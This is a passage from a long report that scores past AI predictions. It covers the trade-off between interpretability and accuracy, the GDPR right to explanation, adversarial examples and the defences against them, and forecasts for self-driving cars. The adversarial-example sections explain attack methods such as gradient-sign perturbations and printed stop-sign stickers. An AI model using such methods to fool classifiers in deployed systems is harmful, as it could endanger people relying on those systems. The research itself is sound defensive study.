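| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Caruana and colleagues didn't include a neural network in this comparison, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That margin would put it at roughly 0.86, about the same as the best readable model.

### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

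Oddly, the same paper opens by saying that machine learning often forces a choice between accuracy and intelligibility. Caruana repeated this in a 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, and DARPA's programme on explanation aimed to avoid the same choice. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that there is "of course a tradeoff" between interpretability and the range of relationships a model can represent. That range is not the same as accuracy, because a model that can represent very complicated relationships is no more accurate for it if the data contain only simple ones.

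Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, became the main critic of the idea that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence for such a trade-off in general. They distinguish tabular data, in which each column means something on its own (age, number of past strokes), from raw data such as pixels or sound. On tabular data, most methods perform about equally well, and it is often hard to beat logistic regression. One of their examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It can require more than 130 facts about a person, yet it seems no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a couple.

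They also offer a reason why simple models do so well. Many different models of the same data often have nearly the lowest possible error, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to understand. Simple models can also do well outside published research. One reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, who was predicting which electric poles might start fires, tried logistic regression "just for laffs" and found that it did as well as the elaborate models the team preferred.

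The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does appear elsewhere. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, and that neural networks have the advantage on raw data. They argue that interpretable neural networks can match opaque ones at recognising images, but these networks are less interpretable than the pneumonia model. Some of them classify a picture by comparing it with earlier examples. A person can see which examples the network used but not how it measured their similarity to the picture.

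The gap is much wider for language, since nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a leading chatbot. Bushnaq estimated that rewriting even a single layer with a sparse autoencoder made a language model much worse. But ordinary design improvements made Cammarata's retrained image network far easier to read, which suggests that the loss in performance isn't fixed.

Caruana's claim that a trade-off is "often" necessary is *borne out* as worded, because it holds for images, sound and text. Many readers took it as a general law, which is only *partly borne out* because it fails for many of the tabular problems in medicine, credit and criminal justice that worried people most.

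### The debate of December 2017

NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference, held a symposium on interpretability in December 2017. The organisers' announcement, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, said that plain black-box models "will not suffice" for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. The programme included a *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* on whether machine learning needs interpretability.

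LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that people don't need to understand a model before they use it. He thought what matters is how well they test it, and he pointed to medicine. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and this was justified because regulators and doctors can judge a drug by its effects on patients.

The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho develops this comparison with drugs in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He says that nobody knows exactly how most drugs work, but that knowing how a drug works helps researchers guess which patients it will suit and avoid unexpected harm. He therefore considers interpretability extremely useful but perhaps not necessary.

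Caruana brought up the pneumonia case, and LeCun conceded only that people have to test carefully. But the case weakens the comparison with drug trials more than that concession suggests. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to patients chosen at random, so they measure the effect of changing the treatment. Developers usually test a model on old records, which show only what happened under the treatment that patients actually received. The pneumonia network had passed a test on old records but had never been tested in a randomized trial.

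Even a real trial might have missed the fault. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have asthma, and that following the model raises their death rate from 5% to 20%, as in the earlier example. That adds seven or eight deaths per 1,000 patients, but better decisions about the other 950 could hide them in the overall death rate. The researchers would then need a reason to look at asthmatics separately. LeCun's argument is strong for systems that have gone through trials like those for medicines, but many have not. Rudin and colleagues mention fertility clinics that use opaque models to choose embryos without any randomised trial.

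Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar case in 2018, just outside the period, noting that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. In an interview with *Wired* that December, he said that people who have to explain such decisions make up a story, and that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. Lipton's warning about misleading explanations supports part of this argument, because a regulator who insists on an explanation may get one that is plausible but misleading.

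Hullman's post quotes a reply by her co-blogger Keith O'Rourke. He argues that prediction models are abstractions that people make and can work out the implications of, so people can't excuse a model they don't understand by saying that human thought isn't understood either. This is convincing for a formula with 56 terms. But O'Rourke makes an exception for abstractions that become too complex, and a large neural network is surely one of them.

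The two sides were closer than they appeared in the debate. Rudin and colleagues don't ask for interpretable models in advertising, or when a person can check and correct the result, as with a program that outlines the chambers of the heart. But in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson advise against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary, and doubt that they ever are.

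This advice depends on the technical claim. If a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to accept the risk of an opaque one. The choice is harder if the opaque model would save more lives. Rudin and colleagues discuss a hypothetical robot surgeon that outperforms human surgeons but can't be understood. They say the dilemma disappears once someone builds an interpretable robot that is just as good, but until then a patient still has to choose between the opaque robot and a human surgeon.

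### A right to an explanation

While researchers debated this question, European law seemed about to settle it. The European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They thought it could force a complete overhaul of widely used techniques, and asked what hope there was of explaining the weights in a complex neural network. Companies that broke the regulation could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

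One of their simulations shows why a person might need such a right. Every simulated loan applicant had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved people only if it was confident that their chance of repaying exceeded 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the 500 records, the lender refused all of them because it had too few records to be confident about the group. An applicant who learned the reason could see that the refusal had nothing to do with their finances.

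Three parts of the law mattered to the dispute:

- Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.
- Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but a recital belongs to the preamble and is not itself binding.

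Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Sandra Wachter's summary, which KDnuggets reprinted in *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018), distinguishes between explaining how a bank's system assesses credit in general and explaining why it refused a particular person. Wachter and colleagues thought the law required only the general explanation. Legislators had put the right to an explanation in a recital and declined the Parliament's proposal to make it binding, so they apparently didn't want it to have full force. But Wachter added that later court decisions could create the right.

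Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that the right was not "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 already provided it under another name. But Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale concluded in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that nobody could firmly say the text required explanations, and that countries might interpret it differently. Goodman and Flaxman became more cautious, writing in a later version of their paper that the law "may" create a right to explanation.

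The public heard a simpler account of the EU rules. In *Can AI Be Taught to Explain Itself?*, Kuang (2017) wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that any decision by a machine would have to be readily explainable. In January 2018, just outside the period, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos went further and tweeted that the rules were "making deep learning illegal". Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) collected the replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that by this reasoning human intelligence would be illegal too. Thomas Dinsmore, of the software company Cloudera, thought companies could meet the requirement without changing how they trained their models. Synced predicted that the law would not outlaw deep learning.

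### What the courts asked for

Deep learning remained legal in Europe after May 2018, but the right to an explanation took longer to settle. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling matters because many automated systems support human decisions instead of replacing them, as Douglas (2025) explains in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*. Without the ruling, a credit agency could have said that the decision was the lender's.

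The court addressed explanations directly in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that under Article 15 the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

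The court also suggested that a firm might satisfy the law by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed something similar, called a counterfactual explanation. KDnuggets gives the example of a person whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000, and who would have got it on £45,000. If x is the applicant's data and f is the model, the task is to

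find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = approve

This only requires running the model on altered data, so a bank can do it with a neural network that nobody understands. The explanation can be true but leave a lot out. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus 1.5 times their debts is at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 could qualify by earning £45,000 or by paying off the debts. A lender that mentions only the income omits the more useful advice.

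The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring, to design them so that the people using them can interpret the output. It doesn't ban neural networks for these purposes. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply them. Legal writers have meanwhile moved on to practical questions, such as how to implement the GDPR's right to an explanation (Loredan, 2026, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*).

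The legal claims get these verdicts:

| Claim | As worded | As understood |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR will create a right to an explanation (Goodman and Flaxman) | Borne out | Partly borne out |
| The GDPR contains no such right (Wachter and colleagues) | Partly borne out | Failed |
| Articles 13 to 15 provide the right (Selbst and Powles) | Borne out | Borne out |
| The rules make deep learning illegal (Domingos, January 2018) | Failed | Failed |

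Goodman and Flaxman were correct that a right to an explanation exists, though the decisive ruling came almost seven years after the law took effect. Readers such as Kuang expected the right to cover every decision by a machine, but it covers far fewer. Wachter and colleagues were correct that the recital creates no right by itself, but the court required more than a general description of the system. Domingos may have been exaggerating to make a point, but his remark was wrong even as a warning that Europe would demand explanations neural networks can't provide, because the court described one that they can.

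### Adoption and whether it was wise

People have put models into wide use without first understanding them. American regulators have cleared many medical devices that rely on deep learning, driverless taxis run on learned models, and millions of people ask language models for medical advice. LeCun's claim that interpretability isn't necessary is therefore *borne out* if it means that people can build, sell and use these systems without it. But most of the audience at a debate about pneumonia patients and medicines would have taken him to mean that doing so can be safe. On that reading the claim is *undecided*, because whether it is safe depends on the use.

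This report gives no verdict on whether it was wise to adopt models before understanding them, because that is a judgement, but some cases are easier to judge than others. Popularity is poor evidence in any of them. Keeping COMPAS's workings secret seems to have brought no gain in accuracy, so there is little reason to use it. The case is much stronger for a network that interprets scans better than any understandable model can, provided that someone has tried it on real patients. Such a trial matters because even an accurate model can be dangerous. The pneumonia network was the most accurate in its project, but it would probably have sent asthmatics with pneumonia home.

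## Could adversarial examples be fixed?

LeCun's case for using models that nobody understands depends on testing them well, but a test on ordinary inputs can miss a whole class of errors. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes one normally trained network for comparison. The network labels 94.78% of its test pictures correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may change each picture very slightly. Szegedy and colleagues reported such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, in 2013. Over the next four years, researchers proposed fixes, broke one another's fixes and argued about whether the problem mattered outside the laboratory.

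### The smallest change that works

Write a picture x as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label the network gives it. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r lying between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum of ‖r‖ and the network's error on the label l, and adjusted the weight until the label just switched.

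This worked on every picture and every network they tried. They made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich" by changing each value by an average of 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Random noise does far less damage. A network trained on handwritten digits still classified 51% of them correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It classified 0% correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size, because those changes were in the few directions where a tiny change makes it fail.

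The examples also fooled networks they had not been made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. Then they made adversarial examples for the first network and tested all three networks on them. The table gives the error rates.

| Change to the digits | First network | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
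|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools the first network | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred rather poorly to a network trained on different data, but slightly larger ones transferred well. This matters for security because an attacker without a copy of the target network can use another one to develop the attack.

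As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets that ordinary test pictures almost never hit, although there is a pocket near almost every picture, much as there is a fraction near every number. They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. Multiplying their limits for the eight layers gives

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

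A small product would have guaranteed that no small change to the input could affect the output much. A large product doesn't by itself prove that the network is vulnerable, since real changes may never be magnified that much, but it leaves open the possibility that small changes have large effects.

They also tried adding a constantly refreshed supply of adversarial examples to the training set. A small network trained this way misclassified under 1.2% of ordinary digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they mention. They suggested that such training might help networks generalise to new inputs. Most later researchers who took up the idea wanted to use it as a defence against adversarial examples.

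### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation that needs no pockets. Take a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the total the same way. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the total moves by

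ε × m × n

CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs that most of this research uses, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Changes that follow the signs of the weights move the total by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical movement then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

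√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned changes have about 55 times the effect, although no single pixel changes more. People have poor intuitions about this because they are not used to thousands of small effects adding up.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose units that behave almost linearly to make training easier. If so, an attacker can treat the network as linear around the picture and take a single step:

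r = ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

Here ∂J/∂x is the gradient of the network's error, J. This attack takes much less computation than the 2013 search. On MNIST, with a larger limit of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, a change to the input that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a much simpler linear model on examples made for a deep network. When both models got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers also found that a network usually stays wrong as an attacker changes the input further in the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

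Five years later, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that networks are almost linear near real images. A network whose units output max(0, total) consists of many flat pieces and is exactly linear within each one. The strict form of the linear account implies that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every point where the straight line between the two crosses into a new piece, and found many crossings, usually more than in a random direction.

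They then tested a weaker version, which required only that the gradient stay roughly the same from piece to piece. Along the way, however, the gradient differed from its value at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack had fewer pieces than ordinary ones and so were more linear, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to come from less linear networks.

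*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, by Montanari and Wu (2022), supports part of the account after all. It proves that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also have adversarial examples. As the number of inputs grows, the probability that one step along the gradient reverses the network's output approaches 1, while the step becomes negligible compared with the input. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along that direction, not in the whole neighbourhood.

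So a network can have this weakness without overfitting or bad data, since an untrained network has neither. The proof doesn't show that the weakness must survive training, however, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found trained networks to be far from linear. Montanari and Wu also mention a rival account, in which ordinary training teaches networks to rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. The 2014 arithmetic is still the best short explanation of how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why trained networks fail.

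### Defences that hid the slope

A fix needs a measure of success. The usual one is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a set limit. In symbols, it is the share of pictures x with correct label y for which

f(x + r) = y for every r whose entries are all between −ε and ε

Researchers can't try every r, so they try a few attacks and report how many pictures the network still classifies correctly. The robust accuracy they measure is therefore only an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. A mathematical proof can set a lower limit, but networks for which such a proof is possible tend to perform badly. One network listed on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

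Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was the first defence to attract wide confidence. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces, using a setting called the temperature, T. For a choice between two labels whose scores differ by d, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose training uses a temperature T of 20 and continues until p is 0.993, which requires a difference of 100. In use, T goes back to 1, and p is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient becomes zero. An attacker who relies on the gradient of p can't tell which way to change the pixels. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of an attack on one network fell from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

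Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the distillation defence in 2016, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Among other changes, they followed the gradient of the network's scores instead of its probabilities, because a gap of 100 between two scores still shrinks as the picture changes, even while the probability looks stuck at 1. Their attacks succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time. Distillation had only made adversarial examples harder to find with the older attacks.

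Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten such methods and evaded them all. Many had looked good because their testers had used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools both it and the classifier. The most resistant method only forced the attacker to make larger changes. The ten proposals had reported their success in different ways, so no single figure summarizes their original results, but none worked as a general solution.

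### Stop signs, a turtle and a rifle

In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that carmakers could ignore the problem. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from different distances and angles, and a neural network still recognised the signs in most of the pictures. An alteration depends on an exact pattern of pixels, which changes as a car approaches, so a car that misreads a sign at 30 metres may read it correctly at 25.

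This was a reasonable conclusion about alterations designed for a single view. But an attacker can design for many views at once by choosing r to maximise

the average, over many views t, of the network's score for the wrong label on t(x + r)

Each t stands for a different angle, distance or lighting. Within the year, Anish Athalye and colleagues used this idea to print a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

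Lu's group replied that these networks only had to classify a picture of a sign, whereas a car's detector must first find the sign in the scene. But in December 2017, Lu and two colleagues did fool two standard detectors with altered stop signs. The changes had to be large, so a person would have noticed them.

None of these experiments fooled a whole car. A car can compare many frames and readings from several kinds of sensor, and may have a map that shows the stop sign. An attacker also has easier options, such as taking the sign down. The experiments refuted the argument that changes in distance and angle make physical attacks impractical, but only traffic records could show whether altered signs have caused crashes.

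### The defence that lasted

In June 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, adversarial training, chooses the network's weights to minimise

the average over the training pictures of [ the largest error that any allowed r can cause ]

For each batch of pictures, training therefore first searches for the changes that most increase the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed pictures.

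Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that took less computation, using their one-step attack. It cut the error on one-step adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist one-step attacks and still fail against a more thorough search. Madry and colleagues used several small steps instead. After each step, their method brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. With ten steps, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

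Madry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. This was lower than the figures reported for other defences, but years of better attacks reduced it by less than two points. Their model scores 44.04% on RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks published three years after the paper.

Many later defences did much worse. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 on RobustBench have robust accuracy below 2%, and one of them scores 0.00%, the same as an undefended network. Another from that period scored 18.50% against AutoAttack, but a more persistent attack reduced that to 7.40%.

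This can still happen easily, as *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) shows. *MeanSparse* added a step to networks that had already been through adversarial training. The step replaces a number inside the network with its average whenever the two differ by less than a set threshold. If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, then 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2.0, while 2.5 passes through unchanged. This was meant to block the small variations that attackers exploit, while keeping most of the useful information.

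Within that band the output is constant, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues knew that this would interfere with training, which is partly why they added the step afterwards. A zero gradient also interferes with attacks that use gradients. Amini and colleagues reported that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.71% to a record 75.28%. When attackers used an approximate gradient for the flat step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without the step. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, where RobustBench lists 42.66% for the original model and 42.25% for the modified one.

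| Defence | First reported | After stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, 2015 | Over 99.5% of attacks failed | No attacks failed |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, 2024 | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the tests of distillation used different attacks and limits. MeanSparse lost only two or three points because it was applied to networks that had already been adversarially trained.

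### How far robust accuracy has risen

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 became the field's standard measure, and a 2021 forecasting contest included it. The best RobustBench result that has held up under further attacks is 73.71%, from a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues. That is nearly 30 points higher than Madry's model, but progress has slowed. The best model in October 2020 reached 65.87%, so the next four years added only about eight points.

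Most of that improvement came from larger-scale adversarial training. The 2024 model used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs plus 300 million images generated by another program, and its network was much larger than those of 2017. No fundamentally different defence has replaced the 2017 method at the top of the list.

Small networks remain well behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) studies a faster form of adversarial training that sometimes collapses and leaves the network defenceless. The method it started from failed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a small network reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, about half a point more than the best earlier fast method. This is useful progress towards training with less compute, but nine years after Madry's paper, researchers were still reporting gains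 as small as half a point.

Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none of them newer than 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust models get 93.65% of unaltered pictures right on average, while the best ordinary model gets 99.50%. They therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of the difference comes from the type of network. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points, against 12.01 for the comparison with the best ordinary model. (The study still ranks MeanSparse first, using the 75.28% that later attacks reduced.)

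On photographs, robust models are usually worse at the ordinary task, so a company that expects few attacks might reasonably choose not to use them. The hope of 2013 that training on adversarial examples would help networks generalise therefore came only partly true, though such training did help small networks on MNIST.

### What closing the gap would cost

If more data and larger networks have produced most of the gains, perhaps more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out, and fitted a formula to their errors:

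error = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the size of the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant, so no amount of computing can bring the total below it. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited artificial pictures of perfect quality.

They estimated that this level is about human performance and that getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. Their record model used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend to almost a billion times more computation than they tested. It could easily be wrong by a large factor, and better training methods would change it. It is still good evidence that the methods of 2024 can't close the gap just by using more computation.

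The changes are supposed to be imperceptible, but on such a small picture a change of 8/255 per value is sometimes enough to turn one animal into another, which helps explain why people would get only 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general AI model from OpenAI, labelled them. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed the object in their official label. In some of these, a different object had appeared, and a majority of the three people made the same mistake as the network.

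So the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human average rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming people would have correctly labelled every picture the model got right. That leaves a gap of about 17 points.

Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate of human ability. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attacks were designed to fool the network. Attacks designed to fool each rater might have lowered their scores. Still, the study shows that part of the apparent failure to fix the problem came from a flawed definition of it. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to calculate with, but it only roughly captures which changes make no difference to a person.

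### Real, unfixed and perhaps harmless

The claim by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are real and general is *borne out*, both as worded and as understood. They had tested a few image networks, and other researchers have since found the same kind of weakness in very different systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go. The attacking program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo. Language models have a similar weakness that nobody has fully fixed.

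The hope of a quick fix *failed*. Few researchers gave a date, but Goodfellow and colleagues saw "an opportunity to fix" the flaw, and Papernot's results made a fix look close. Twelve years after the first of those papers, the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of slightly altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Madry and colleagues claimed more cautiously that networks can be made resistant to a defined class of attacks, which is *partly borne out*. Their method gives resistance that has survived years of attempts to break it, but the resistance is incomplete and the method reduces accuracy.

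It is still not known whether a complete fix is possible. In 2023 FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe. This is a much easier standard than perfect accuracy on altered photographs, so FAR.AI's forecast was quite pessimistic.

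The predictions about physical harm are harder to score. Lu and colleagues' technical claim *failed*, since altered objects can fool networks from many distances and angles. The advice in their title, not to worry, gets no verdict. Clune's fear that attackers could send a self-driving car into a billboard is *undecided*. Researchers have demonstrated the techniques such an attack would need, but a crash would also require an attacker willing to use them and a car that relied on one network's interpretation of one scene.

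## When would cars drive themselves?

In 2017, members of the public could not yet hail a car without a driver, though several companies had said that they soon would. Most forecasts about self-driving cars name a year, but they can still be hard to score because people disagree about what counts as driverless. In September 2026, cars with nobody at the wheel gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, and Rodney Brooks was still arguing that they weren't truly driverless.

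### From the family car to the mapped taxi

Engineers divide automation into levels, which the engineering society SAE defines. Four of them matter here:

| Level | What the car does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a stated area and stated conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
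| 5 | Drives itself anywhere, in any conditions | Nothing |

A Level 4 car doesn't have to drive outside its mapped area or in snow, but a Level 5 car does. Executives who promised "fully autonomous" cars often didn't say which level they meant, and reporters guessed. Autovista24's *BMW sees chance for full autonomy by 2021* says that Volvo, Audi and Ford were aiming for Level 5 by 2020 or 2021. VOA gives the same dates for all three companies, but says they were aiming for Level 4.

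The everyday meaning of "self-driving car" changed too. According to Brooks, it originally meant a car that a family might own and tell where to go, with no driver on board or working remotely. The term now means a taxi service without a human driver. He wrote that, as of January 2026, nobody claimed to have reached Level 5.

He describes the change as a quiet retreat by the industry, but some companies had announced taxis from the start. Ford said in August 2016 that its first driverless cars would go to fleets, and that sales to the public would take several years longer. A fleet owner can keep its cars on streets it has mapped and call them in when the weather turns bad, but few private buyers would accept such limits. By contrast, hardly anyone in 2016 mentioned the people in remote centres.

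### Promises with a date

Chris Urmson ran Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In a 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, he called the driver the "least reliable part of the car". His eldest son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving test in about four and a half years, and Urmson said the team was determined that the boy would never have to take it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*. In late 2019, when that time was up, Waymo was carrying a small group of approved riders around one suburb of Phoenix. Urmson had become more cautious by May 2018, when he expected to see the cars "in real numbers in five to 10 years", according to Fortune's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race* (2018). Waymo's fleet of 3,000 arguably meets that description.

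The Chinese search company Baidu said in December 2015 that it would put self-driving cars on the roads within three years and mass-produce them within five, as Meng (2015) reported in *Baidu 'self-driving' cars to hit roads in 3 yrs*. Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015) described the three-year goal as public access, which is the more useful reading because Baidu had already tested its car on the roads. Baidu's taxis took their first public passengers in 2019, with a safety driver at the wheel, and paid rides without a safety driver followed in 2022. Fortune (2016) reported that the company also planned to operate in ten Chinese cities within three years.

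Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, grew more optimistic over time. In October 2014 he expected that in five or six years people could go to sleep in their car and wake up at their destination, and that regulators would take another two or three years to approve it. In September 2015 he expected the technology to be ready in 2018 and approval to take one to three years more, according to Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*. The World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) reports a later announcement by Tesla that a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but that drive never took place.

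Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial operation by 2021. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* notes that Ford had previously been modest about self-driving cars. Ford invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI in 2017, but Argo closed in 2022 without producing the fleet. According to Gizmodo Australia's review of failed forecasts, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2021, human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides.

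Richard Holman, General Motors' head of foresight and trends, said in May 2016 that most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. GM's subsidiary Cruise planned to open a fully driverless service in San Francisco by the end of 2019. Emerj quotes Dan Ammann, who ran Cruise, postponing the launch because the company needed many more miles of testing. Cruise opened the service to the public in 2022.

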